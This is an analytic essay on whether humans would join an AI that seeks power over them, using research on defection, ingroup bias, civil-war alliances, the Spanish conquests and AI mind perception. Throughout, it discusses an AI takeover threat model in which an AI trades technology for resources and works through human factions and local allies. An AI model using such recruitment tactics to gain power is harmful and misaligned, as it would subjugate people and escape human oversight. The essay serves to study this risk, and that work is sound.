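# Would people side with an AI as they side with a human faction?

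## What does it mean to join a side, and why might an AI be different?

In wars, coups and revolutions, people often change sides, usually towards the side they expect to win. Nobody knows whether they would do the same for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that sought power over humans. They might treat it as one more contender for power. Or they might hold out longer than they would against a human faction, because of loyalty to other people, bias against machines and disgust. Political scientists and economists have models of desertion and revolt, and social psychologists have half a century of experiments on "us" and "them", but nearly all of that work concerns humans dealing with humans.

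In the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI outside human control could offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind in AI, in return for resources. Some of the benefits might be easy to verify on the spot. A country that refused would also have to worry that the leading powers would pull further ahead, or that another government would take the deal. Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to accept, and hoped that even China or Russia would turn down such a Faustian bargain. "One might hope that," Shulman answered, but he pointed again to rivalry, promised rewards and the fear that others would accept first. He thought it plausible that human factions, each looking after itself, would carry out much of the subjugation of humanity, as local allies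 had helped the Spanish conquistadors.

Patel objects that the AI would probably turn on whoever helped it. That is a good reason to refuse, but it applies equally to a treacherous human ally. Neither speaker mentioned that a minister might think the deal profitable and still refuse it because the other party is not human.

### Using, preferring, obeying and siding

People already do many things with AI systems that resemble taking their side, and the most common is using them. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which some players of economic games could hand their decisions to ChatGPT, and others had to. The payouts went to the two human players and ChatGPT had nothing to win, so a player who delegated to it was not taking its side.

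A person may also prefer an AI's judgement. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* covers a 2024 study in which 64% of participants favoured an algorithm over a person for deciding how much money they earned, although they were happier with the decisions that humans made. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes an experiment on moral verdicts in which participants accepted a manager's judgement about equally often whether the manager was an AI or a human. Someone who wants a computer to set the bonuses, or accepts its ruling, is letting it judge between the parties, which is different from siding with it as one of them.

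Obedience does not require a preference. A driver may follow the route a dispatch program assigns while resenting it, and people under military occupation obey the occupier without having joined it.

Siding with an AI here means knowingly helping an AI contender against other humans. This excludes helping an AI with something that isn't directed against other people, and it excludes helping one unknowingly. Patel imagined an AI that pretends to be the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicates, and asks someone for a server farm. Anyone who agreed would have helped the AI, perhaps decisively, but would have chosen to deal with gangsters.

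No study has measured the whole choice to side with an AI. Participants would need to know that one contender was an AI and have some sign of who was winning. The experiment would also need a human contender for comparison, and joining would have to cause real harm to other people. Researchers have measured parts of this choice, mostly with small sums of money.

### The joining threshold

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, gives the standard account of how one person's choice to join depends on everyone else's. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. For example, one worker will walk out of a factory alone, while another waits until half the workforce has left. Each person who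 joins raises the count, so a few early joiners can bring in a crowd, but nobody will follow them if their number doesn't meet anyone else's threshold.

A person's joining threshold is how likely a contender's victory must look, or how many others must already have joined it, before that person joins too. The two usually rise together because recruits make victory more likely. A high threshold delays joining but doesn't rule it out. Someone who would join a human faction at even odds, but an AI only when its victory looked nearly certain, would hold out longer against the AI and might still join it eventually.

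The economist Gordon Tullock had modelled revolution as a pure bandwagon, in which people join the rebels as soon as doing so benefits them more. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) offered an explanation for why some people hold out longer than others. People face rewards and punishments for the side they take in public, but they also feel psychological discomfort when that side differs from the one they privately favour. They switch only when the advantage of switching outweighs this discomfort. Kuran's example is Iran in 1978 and 1979, where many of the Shah's supporters moved over to Ayatollah Khomeini as the Shah's defeat grew likelier, while some stayed loyal at great risk even after his fall. On Kuran's account, the last to leave were those who had most sincerely preferred the Shah.

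In Kuran's model, people who publicly support a side they don't believe in feel the discomfort of professing something false. Joining an AI's side might also make people lose self-respect and a sense of belonging, because they feel that the side is "not us". Someone who sincerely believes that an AI would govern better than the present government tells no lie by supporting it, but might still feel like a traitor.

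Kuran's model also assumes that each person has too little influence to change the outcome, and so ignores the outcome when choosing. That fits a shopkeeper better than a head of state, whose refusal might stop an AI. Shulman's point about rivals partly restores the assumption. If a leader believes that another country will take the deal anyway, refusing no longer seems to protect anyone, and the leader weighs only private gains and losses.

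### Ingroups, outgroups and a table of points

An identity cost presupposes that a person sees some group as "us". Psychologists call that group the ingroup, and the people seen as "them" the outgroup. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) defines a group by what its members think and feel. They see themselves as belonging to the same category, have some emotional stake in it, and roughly agree about what the group and their membership are worth. In social identity theory, a person's social identity is the part of their self-image that comes from such memberships. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their groups to compare well with others, and they favour their own side partly to achieve this. By this definition, being biologically human is not enough to make humanity someone's ingroup; they also have to feel that they belong to it.

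The theory grew out of a surprising result from Tajfel's experiments on how little it takes to make people favour their own group, which he published in 1970 in Scientific American's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. The first experiment used 64 Bristol schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen who already knew one another, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Boys guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The researchers then told each boy privately which group he belonged to. They said the groups were based on the boys' answers, but had assigned them at random. Each boy divided money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could give nothing to himself.

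The boys made these choices from printed tables. Lemyre and Smith (1985), in *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reproduce one in Tajfel's format. At one end, the chooser gives 19 points to a member of his own group and 1 to a member of the other. In the middle, each gets 13. At the other end, his own group's member gets 7 and the other group's member gets 25. Each step towards the first end gives his own side one more point and the other side two fewer, so favouring his own group lowers the total number of points awarded.

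The boys favoured their own group anyway. Fairness also influenced their choices, but when a table made them choose between their group's absolute gain and its lead over the other group, they tended to choose the lead. Psychologists now use the name "minimal group experiment" for any study that sorts people on a trivial basis and measures whether they favour their own group. The result has held up. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested it well beyond the usual Western students, and Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that the favouritism appeared in every country, though its size varied.

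If a meaningless label can make schoolboys partial, the label "human" might do much more. But the boys were giving away somebody else's money, and nobody offered them anything to change groups. Turner came a little closer to testing personal sacrifice in an experiment where participants divided rewards between themselves and a stranger. They kept relatively less when the stranger belonged to their own trivial group. Lemyre and Smith sorted students into groups by lot and found that those who had been able to favour their own group reported higher self-esteem than those who had not yet had the chance. This gives some support to the idea of an identity cost, though it doesn't show that people feel worse after deserting their group.

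Researchers also dispute whether groups drive the effect. Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey ran seven experiments without any groups, reported in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025). More than 1,400 people assigned money to a single stranger, knowing only whether the stranger had made the same choice or estimate as they had or, in one version, had got the same result in a coin toss. On average they gave 43.1% more to a stranger who matched them. In the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), Deschrijver called the coin toss result the biggest surprise. In an older experiment by Michael Billig and Tajfel, however, random group labels affected people more than similarity without groups did. Probably both groups and individual differences matter. The distinction is important for AI because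 an explanation based on groups applies only if people see the AI as part of a "them", whereas one based on difference requires only that the AI be unlike the person dealing with it, which it plainly is.

Social identity theory allows that people may leave their group. Tajfel and Turner thought that people in an intense conflict can hardly conceive of going over to the enemy, because the penalties are severe and words like "traitor" carry such shame. But they also held that people whose group gives them little to be proud of will try to leave it or improve its standing. They cited evidence that members of subordinate groups had often rated the dominant group above their own, though this pattern was already changing when they wrote. So although the theory predicts loyalty to humanity, it also implies that people who find little to be proud of in being human might abandon that loyalty.

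### What could make an AI harder to join

Loyalty to other humans would raise the threshold for joining an AI by making it more painful to leave them. It might also make joining lonelier. Kuran counts camaraderie and social support among the things that members of a movement give one another, and someone who defects to a human faction can expect some of both. The first person to join an AI would find no human company, but there would be plenty by the time a thousand people had joined. If that is right, loyalty should hold back the earliest joiners most and weaken as more people join.

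Bias against machines is a reaction to the AI itself, so it could persist even in someone who felt no loyalty to other people. Ali Ladak, Matti Wilks and colleagues use "substratism" for a moral bias against AI, which in practice means giving an AI less moral weight because it is not made of biological material. Their abstract in the University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026) reports that people grant AIs very little moral concern, even when the AIs are described as indistinguishable from humans. The bias may extend to behaviour. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) cites several recent studies in which people cooperated significantly less with AI agents than with humans under similar conditions. Neither finding settles whether people would side with an AI, because people can join a side without caring about its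 welfare, just as many who join a feared human faction do not care about its leaders.

Disgust is the most speculative of these barriers. A better offer can make up for a drawback, but someone revolted by the idea of serving a machine may refuse without considering the offer. Others, who talk to AI systems every day, may feel no such disgust.

### What could make it no harder, or easier

All three barriers depend on people noticing that the side they are joining is an AI's, and they may not. In Shulman's picture, the AI works through human factions that pursue their own aims, so a general or an official might seem to face an ordinary choice between two groups of people, one of which has the support of a very capable AI. Someone who knew that the AI was itself a contender would still be siding with an AI, but joining familiar people could make that less of a threat to their sense of identity.

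An AI's strangeness might also work in its favour. Tajfel and Turner argue that groups compete for standing only with outgroups that seem worth comparing themselves to. In one of Turner's experiments, students showed more bias on some measures against a rival team from their own kind of degree course than against one from a different kind. Neighbouring nations and rival parties are obvious comparisons, but an AI may be too unlike people to provoke that sort of rivalry, at least until it competes with them for status.

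People may resent an AI less than they would a human in the same position. TechRound reports an experiment by Suhas Vijayakumar, Yuna Yang and David DeFranza of University College Dublin's business school, in which participants could accept $0.10 or reject it and get nothing. When the offer supposedly came from an AI, 49.2% accepted it, compared with about 37% when it came from a human. Rejecting the money gained participants nothing, so those who did were probably protesting against a stingy offer. The researchers found that people tend to see AI as guided by reason and humans as guided by emotion, which may make a bad offer from an AI feel less insulting. By the same logic, a government unwilling to yield to its neighbour might find it easier to yield to an AI. But an experiment with ten cents at stake is weak evidence for that, and just over half of the participants rejected the AI's offer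 too.

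## How readily do people change sides among humans?

Whether people would be slower to join an AI than a human faction depends on how quickly they join human factions, which in civil wars is often quite quickly. *Capturing group alignments* (Otto, Scharpf and Gohdes, 2020) tracked how the major armed groups stood towards their governments between 1989 and 2007, and found that more than 25% of the groups changed their alignment. Not all of these groups went over to an enemy. The paper also had a category for groups with no relationship to the government, so a militia that stopped fighting for the government could count as having changed alignment.

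Christia (2012), in *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, counted shifts of alliance in civil wars with several warring parties. On average, each war had about one shift every three years, and 46% of the original parties split internally in some way. These figures describe organisations, whose commanders mostly decide what they do. Christia quotes the reporter Dexter Filkins, who recalled that in Afghanistan the Taliban might have four thousand soldiers one day and half as many the next, because whole gangs of fighters had made a deal with the other side.

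### Joining the winner, but not too strong a winner

Christia's rule of thumb is that warring groups try to side with the winner, so long as they have a credible guarantee that the winner won't strip them of power afterwards. Such a guarantee is hard to get in a civil war because no higher authority can enforce a deal. A strong ally can promise a weak one a share of the government and then purge it once their common enemy is gone. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Christia concludes that each group wants to be in a "minimum winning coalition", an alliance just big enough to win, with few partners to share the spoils and none strong enough to dominate the group.

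A made-up example shows why this leads to so much switching. Suppose three militias have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, any two can beat the third, and the winners divide the spoils in proportion to strength. The smallest militia would get 25/65 of the spoils (38%) by joining the strongest, but 25/60 (42%) by joining the middle one, so it joins the middle one. The two allies then do well, and the middle militia grows to 45 while the one that was strongest shrinks to 30. The smallest would now get 25/70 (36%) by staying with its ally and 25/55 (45%) by joining the enemy, so it leaves the winning side.

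In Christia's theory, groups join the strongest party only when it looks able to win outright. Before that, they tend to combine against it, so the common view that everyone drifts towards whoever is ahead needs correcting. On this theory, switching should be most frequent when the sides are evenly matched, and rarer when one of them, such as a strong government, is far ahead. Christia based the theory on the wars in Afghanistan and Bosnia and tested it against 53 multiparty civil wars.

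In Afghanistan in the 1990s, people both joined the likely winner and turned against it. Alliances among the factions kept changing until the Taliban began to look unstoppable, and by the time the Taliban reached Kabul in 1996, many of their men had previously fought for other groups. But the fear of a dominant partner remained. MIT News' *How civil wars evolve* recounts that in May 1997 the Uzbek leader Abdul Malik Pahlawan made a power-sharing agreement with the Taliban and let them into the northern city of Mazar-i-Sharif, then turned on them two days later.

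Other scholars of civil war accept that power matters but doubt that it explains as much as Christia thinks. Three of them reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2*, by McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues (2013), which also includes Christia's reply. Costantino Pischedda objected that leaving an alliance because it has become too strong prolongs the war, which costs lives and risks defeat. He also pointed to Bosnia, where Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 and 1994 although the Serbs were stronger than either. Christia answered that a weak group may reasonably prefer a longer war to being at a stronger ally's mercy, and that in Bosnia the balances of power that mattered had become regional. The second answer is less convincing because it isn't clear in advance when regional balances should matter instead of national ones.

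Pischedda noted that guerrilla movements usually start as small, lightly armed bands facing a much stronger army. If everyone waited for signs of victory before joining, nobody would join, yet some people do.

Patel worries that an AI would turn on its helpers. This is also a commitment problem, and perhaps a severe one, because the AI might be much stronger than any human group that helped it. Politicians who refused its offer for that reason would be treating it the way Christia expects them to treat an overbearing human ally. A fair test of loyalty to humanity would therefore compare the AI with a human contender that was just as strong and whose promises were just as hard to enforce.

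### Rewards, protection and local quarrels

A local commander may care much more about beating a hated neighbour than about who holds power nationally. Seymour (2014), in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars*, studied Sudan and found that in weak states, where little prevents groups from switching, they defect for military help in their own local struggles or for material gains, which can include cash, land titles or control of a lucrative resource.

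*Sudan War* (2025), from the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy (TIMEP), describes warlords changing sides in the current war between Sudan's army and a paramilitary force called the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), while civilians suffer extreme violence from both. The militia commander Abu Aqla Keikal joined the RSF in 2023 and the army in October 2024. Less than three months later, the army retook Wad Madani, the capital of the state where his men were based. Keikal may have guessed correctly who would win, but his men had joined the army's campaign by then, so his switch may also have helped bring about the victory.

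In 2026 two senior RSF commanders, known as Saffana and Al-Nour Al-Goba, also went over to the army. *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?*, by the conflict-data organisation ACLED, attributes the RSF's fractures largely to money. The RSF had held its alliance of militias together with the spoils of war, which dwindled after it lost Khartoum and other profitable territory. Fighters from outside the leadership's community also complained that they got worse weapons and medical care. The army recruited Al-Goba partly through kinship, which might be expected to keep people loyal. It negotiated with him through Musa Hilal, his former commander and a member of the same branch of the same clan.

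A commander who wants to switch sides must also be able to bring the group along. In *The Grass Is Always Greener?* (2018), Sabine Otto argues that a group is more willing to switch when the state is weak and when many other armed groups are on its present side. Its capacity to switch depends on its cohesion. Otto expected groups that had splintered from a larger one to be more homogeneous, and so better able to move together. Data on side-switching between 1989 and 2007 supported the general argument that both incentives and capacity matter. By the same reasoning, a small, tightly knit company might switch to an AI's side more easily than a large ministry, even if their leaders were equally willing.

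Some groups switch mainly to survive. Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, studied Sunni insurgents in Iraq who joined forces with the state they had been fighting, and compared them with groups in Kashmir and Sri Lanka. He found that lethal competition among insurgents was an important cause of switching. When a rival rebel faction is killing a group's members, the government may be the only protector strong enough to help.

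Kalyvas (2008), in *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, studied side-switching by individuals rather than armed groups. Ethnic defection means collaborating with an organisation hostile to the ethnic group one is associated with, and Kalyvas found it to be more common than is widely thought. The best predictors were how much territory each side controlled and how much violence the insurgents had already committed. An army that controls a village can get cooperation from people who prefer the other side, while past killings by insurgents leave relatives who want revenge.

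Kalyvas also argued that defection often starts with an organisation seeking collaborators rather than with individuals eager to defect. Fonzi's *Political Violence in a Borderland* describes a similar pattern in the part of Greek Macedonia that Italy occupied during the Second World War. The Italian authorities at first had little interest in arming any ethnic group, and turned to local minorities only when resistance grew and they needed help to regain control. A low rate of collaboration may therefore mean only that no one has tried to recruit collaborators.

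### Commanders switch more easily than their followers

Christia argues that shared identity does not determine who allies with whom. Religion, language and ethnicity change little during a war, she reasons, so if they decided alliances, the alliances should be stable too, but they shift constantly. In her account, any two groups could become allies, because leaders choose allies for reasons of power and then look for something they share with the new ally and not with the new enemy.

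But Christia also grants that identity has emotional weight for ordinary members, which is why leaders invent these justifications. Mampilly, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, argued that the justifications often fail. His main example was the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka. Their eastern commander, Karuna Amman, broke away in 2004 and aligned himself with the government. Eastern Tamils had real grievances, since they had supplied more troops and suffered more casualties than northerners without getting an equal share of the leadership. Many still refused to follow him, and the two sides killed each other in large numbers. Mampilly reported something similar in southern Sudan, where fighters deserted leaders who had aligned with the government in Khartoum. Some of these fighters understood the tactical reasons for the alignment but still found it distasteful.

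Christia replied that a hostile reaction among some followers does not refute a theory of when leaders realign. That is a fair defence, but the reaction matters here because it is close to the identity cost described earlier. A leader who feels little of that cost personally might still lose fighters because of it, and would then be less valuable to the new ally, who presumably wanted those fighters.

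Some leaders also refuse to switch sides. In the same roundtable, Staniland noted that the Afghan commander Ahmad Shah Massoud kept resisting the Taliban when others joined them or fled, and that Yugoslavia's Communists never aligned with the fascist Ustashe during the Second World War. Staniland and Mampilly also thought Christia had set up a straw man, because few scholars believe identity always overrides power. Christia responded with a list of scholars who do treat ethnic loyalties as more or less fixed once a war begins.

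Later statistical work has given identity a larger role. Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together?*, examined every pair of rebel groups fighting the same government at the same time between 1946 and 2015. Pairs that claimed to fight for the same constituency were more likely to ally. The effect was larger and more robust when the constituency was ideological, such as a social class, than when it was ethnic. The researchers think this is because rebel groups of the same ethnicity have similar aims but compete for the same recruits, so each has reason to fear that the other will try to absorb it. Groups with a shared ideology also tended to make formal alliances, while those with a shared ethnicity tended to make only informal ones.

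Balcells and colleagues measured alliances among rebels, not defections to the enemy. They report that the Moro National Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist movement in the Philippines, avoided cooperating with Communist fighters in its early days because doing so might have alienated its supporters and its patrons in the Muslim world. A human group that allied with an AI might also worry about alienating its supporters.

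Ideology can also lead people to leave their side. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (2015) reports, from a survey of former combatants in Colombia, that people who had joined an insurgent group for ideological reasons were less likely to defect overall, but more likely to switch sides or leave the war when the group departed from its ideology. If loyalty to humanity works like this, the people most committed to humanity might also be the quickest to give up on human leaders who seemed to have betrayed what it stood for.

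### Tlaxcala and Cortés

Most of these wars were between people who had lived alongside one another for generations. In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, Shulman's comparison, the two sides had much less in common. Before 1519 the peoples of central Mexico had never seen a European or a horse, and the Spanish shared neither their language nor their religion.

The army that destroyed the Aztec empire was made up almost entirely of people from the region. According to Kokotajlo (2020), *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Hernán Cortés landed with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, where the Aztecs ruled several million people. By the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Even the lowest estimate gives him 80 local allies for every Spaniard. Estimates of the defenders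 also vary widely, from 80,000 to 300,000.

Kokotajlo, who writes about risks from AI and says he is not a historian, says that these allies resented Aztec rule. That fits subject peoples such as the Totonacs of the Gulf coast, who paid tribute to Tenochtitlan and were among the first to join. It does not fit Tlaxcala, the most important ally, which was an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and cut off from trade but never conquered. Kokotajlo describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling when Cortés retreated there in the summer of 1520, but it had become his ally months earlier, after its army fought him in September 1519 and failed to destroy him. Its leaders were already enemies of the Aztecs and had just seen how well the Spaniards fought.

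When Cortés returned to Tlaxcala in July 1520, the Aztecs had driven him out of Tenochtitlan. He had lost hundreds of Spaniards and many more Tlaxcalans, and he no longer looked like a winner. The Aztecs sent envoys to propose that Tlaxcala join them against the Spaniards. Xicotencatl the Younger, one of Tlaxcala's war leaders, favoured accepting, but the other lords overruled him and stayed with Cortés. The following year, Cortés had Xicotencatl hanged for desertion. The Tlaxcalans were much more like the Aztecs than like the Spaniards, but they seem to have feared the Aztecs more.

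Kokotajlo notes that many city-states stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to remain neutral, and others joined Cortés but later abandoned him. Smallpox was killing people on every side, including rulers, which made old arrangements easier to overturn.

Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region in violation of their treaties. This is about right for most of the allies. Tlaxcala did better than most, since the Spanish Crown let it keep its own governing council and gave it privileges that other towns lacked. But after joining the Spanish to defeat the empire that threatened it, Tlaxcala lost its independence to the Crown, which demanded tribute in maize. Epidemics also killed most of the population of central Mexico over the following century.

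In Peru, an ally did turn against the Spanish. Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an Inca civil war, and later ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital and his followers became discouraged. By the time he rebelled, the Spanish had consolidated their position, partly with his help.

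### Soviet citizens in German service

Many Soviet citizens ended up serving the German forces during Germany's war against the Soviet Union, even though Nazi doctrine classed Slavs as racially inferior. German planners also expected millions of Soviet citizens to starve so that the army and the German population could eat. Estimates of the number who served run from about 600,000 to 1.4 million, depending partly on whether they count only armed units or also the auxiliaries, known as Hiwis, who cooked, drove, dug and carried ammunition.

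Hunger was the main reason many of them changed sides. The Germans captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers during the war, and roughly 3 million of these died, most from starvation, disease, exposure or shooting. About 2 million were dead by early 1942. A prisoner in the camps that first winter could see that he would probably die if he stayed, and a recruiter who offered him soup and a coat was offering him a way to survive. He couldn't safely go home either, because Stalin's government treated surrender as a form of treason.

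Others had political reasons. Some had lost relatives or farms to collectivisation and Stalin's terror. Many people from the Baltic states and western Ukraine had been Soviet citizens only since 1939 or 1940, and against their will, so they probably didn't think they were deserting their own side. Some wanted national independence and saw Germany as a lesser evil. Others shared the Nazis' hatred of Jews, or saw a chance to gain power over their neighbours by becoming policemen.

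These motives make the total a poor measure of how many people willingly sided with Germany. A starving man who agreed to peel potatoes for his captors was closer to obeying, in the sense described earlier, than to joining a side, while one who volunteered to hunt partisans had clearly joined. A great many people fell between these cases. They took the first step to stay alive and then found that they had committed themselves to the German side.

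The timing of German recruitment among Soviet citizens does not suggest that people simply joined the side they expected to win. In 1941, when German victory looked most likely, Hitler opposed arming Soviet citizens. Local commanders recruited helpers anyway, and recruitment grew as the army ran short of men, which is broadly consistent with Kalyvas's argument about demand. The best-known formation, under the captured Soviet general Andrei Vlasov, got its first full division only in the winter of 1944–45, when Germany was plainly losing. Many of its men had already served Germany and had nowhere else to go.

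Loyalty gained in this way was often weak. In August 1943 a brigade of former prisoners under Vladimir Gil, which had been fighting partisans for the SS, killed many of its German officers and joined the partisans. That autumn the German command moved many of its eastern battalions to western Europe, partly because it no longer trusted them near the Soviet lines. In May 1945 Vlasov's first division switched sides and fought SS troops in Prague.

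### What carries over to an AI

These cases rule out some easy arguments that people would never side with an AI. People have joined strangers whose language they couldn't speak and served a regime that despised them. The risk that a strong ally might betray them has not always deterred people, though Christia's work suggests that it often makes them hesitate.

In the Soviet case, however, the Germans looked down on the people they recruited. The contempt that matters most for AI runs the other way, because people biased against machines would look down on the AI recruiting them. Mampilly's deserters are a closer parallel, since they found their leaders' new allies distasteful and often refused to go along.

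The Mexican case also differs from the AI case because the people who dealt with the Spaniards soon recognised them as men, however strange they seemed. As Kokotajlo points out, the popular story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god is mostly legend, since most of them did not take the idea seriously. The Spaniards ate, bled and died, and wanted gold and land. Tlaxcala's lords bound the alliance by familiar means, such as giving daughters to Cortés's captains. Nobody could become an AI's relative by marriage, although its human partners could still offer such ties. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, which would look much more like the historical cases.

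The examples also cannot show how often people turn strangers away, because conquests that succeeded with local help are famous, while would-be conquerors who found no allies mostly sailed home or died. The civil war datasets are better because they include groups that did not change sides, but even the most different groups in them are neighbours.

In these cases, people do not seem to become steadily less willing to change sides as the other side becomes more foreign. Rebels of the same ethnicity may fight each other, and the Tlaxcalans preferred the Spaniards to a people much like themselves. If being human were just one more shared trait, like a language or a religion, we would expect an AI to find recruits too. But every contender in these cases was human, so the evidence cannot show whether being human is just one more trait or the one on which all the others depend.

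The human contenders also needed their allies. Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan with 1,000 men, and the German army could not easily replace its Hiwis. This gave the allies bargaining power, at least while the fighting lasted, and Tlaxcala's privileges were partly a reward for its help. An AI would have a similar reason to treat people well if it still depended on them to run its power stations and guard its buildings, but less reason if it could replace them with machines. A potential ally who expected to be replaced might hold out longer, or might hurry to make a deal while the AI still needed human help.

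## Do people see an AI as something that can have a side?

When Tlaxcala's lords allied themselves with Cortés, they could see that he wanted gold and land, that his men fought as one force, and that he treated towns that helped him differently from towns that resisted. A flood can destroy a city as thoroughly as an army can, but people don't side with a flood, because it has no aims and can't favor those who help it.

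Someone who joins a contender for gain or safety needs to believe four things about it. It must have aims of its own, or there is nothing to help it achieve. It must act as a unit, so that a deal with one part binds the rest. It must be able to tell supporters from opponents, or supporters will fare no better than anyone else. And its promises to supporters must be believable, which was already the hard part in the civil wars Christia studied. Someone who joins out of conviction may not care much about being recognised or rewarded.

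These conditions concern what people believe about an AI, and those beliefs may be wrong. If an AI sought power while everyone thought it was office software, it would have no knowing supporters. People could also follow an AI that had no aims because they imagined it had some. The evidence on these beliefs comes mostly from American surveys and from experiments with today's chatbots and robots, none of which were contenders for power.

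### Aims of its own

People can't observe an AI's aims, so they guess, as they do with animals and with each other. Psychologists call this mind perception, which covers how much agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling) people credit something with. Two people can disagree about the same creature. In Sentience Institute's *Kurt Gray on human-robot interaction and mind perception* (2022), a podcast interview, the psychologist Kurt Gray recalled that when his parents' two akitas stared at a wall, he saw dogs thinking about nothing, while his parents thought the dogs might be nostalgic.

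The distinction between agency and experience comes from an online survey about thirteen characters, reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The characters included a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot called Kismet, and the respondents themselves. In each of the 2,399 completed questionnaires, a respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which was more able to feel pain. The researchers averaged the answers and looked for mental capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters.

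Eighteen mental capacities formed two clusters. Eleven, including hunger, fear, pain and consciousness, made up experience, and the other seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, made up agency. Respondents saw God as having a lot of agency and little experience. The robot Kismet also scored higher on agency than on experience, though its agency score was far below God's.

When comparing two characters, respondents tended to say that the one with more agency would deserve more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and that the one with more experience would be more painful to harm (0.85).

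An AI needs agency much more than experience to have a side. Gray said in the interview that people see a corporation like Google as thinking more than feeling. People often join and betray corporations and governments without supposing that these organizations can feel pain.

But agency in this sense isn't quite the same as having aims. A route planner plans, remembers and communicates, but few drivers believe it cares where they go. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) objected that the two clusters may capture how people tell different beings apart rather than how they divide up mental life. Their four studies pointed to three clusters, which were roughly bodily sensations, social emotions, and perceiving and thinking. So a person could rate an AI highly for thinking without believing that it wants anything.

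Pollsters have mostly asked whether AI has feelings, not whether it wants anything, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in May 2026 agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". Respondents could agree with that statement while thinking only of animals.

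An older figure is nearly as high. TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* reports that 67% of 300 people in a University of Waterloo study believed ChatGPT could reason, feel and be aware in some way. But the researchers, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, had asked for a rating from 1 to 100, and the 67% included everyone who answered above 1.

People sound much more sceptical when researchers ask them for a probability. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They told respondents that a system with subjective experience would perceive and feel things from its own point of view. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among the AI researchers.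 The public's mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. The public's median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100.

Surveys that asked a yes-or-no question had similar results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 17% of 1,099 US adults believed that sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that about one in five said yes in 2023, so belief was not obviously growing.

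Pauketat and colleagues also asked their questions of 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where many psychologists recruit participants. Only 11% of them said yes, although they had much more experience of AI than the national sample. Experiments that rely on Prolific may therefore understate how much mind the wider public sees in AI. All these answers date from 2024, though, when chatbots could do much less than they can now.

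Saying that a chatbot is conscious is different from believing it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes the two, and also distinguishes calling a chatbot conscious outright from implying it with a phrase like "it cares". The same is true of aims. Drivers say that the satnav "wants" them to turn left, but this doesn't show that they think it has desires.

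More people seem to worry that AI will act on its own than believe that it has feelings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This needn't mean that they think AI has aims, since people also worry about brakes failing. But acting on its own is at least closer to what a side in a conflict does than experiencing feelings is.

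### One AI or many?

Psychologists use the word entitativity for how much people see a collection of individuals as a single unit that acts together. An orchestra has much more of it than people waiting at a bus stop.

AI as a whole barely resembles a single group that could have a side. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,119 US adults named the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots came first with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8% and images and videos with 7%. Smaller groups thought of the internet or search engines. Most of these answers describe kinds of product made by rival companies, so "AI" in this sense is not a group that anyone can join.

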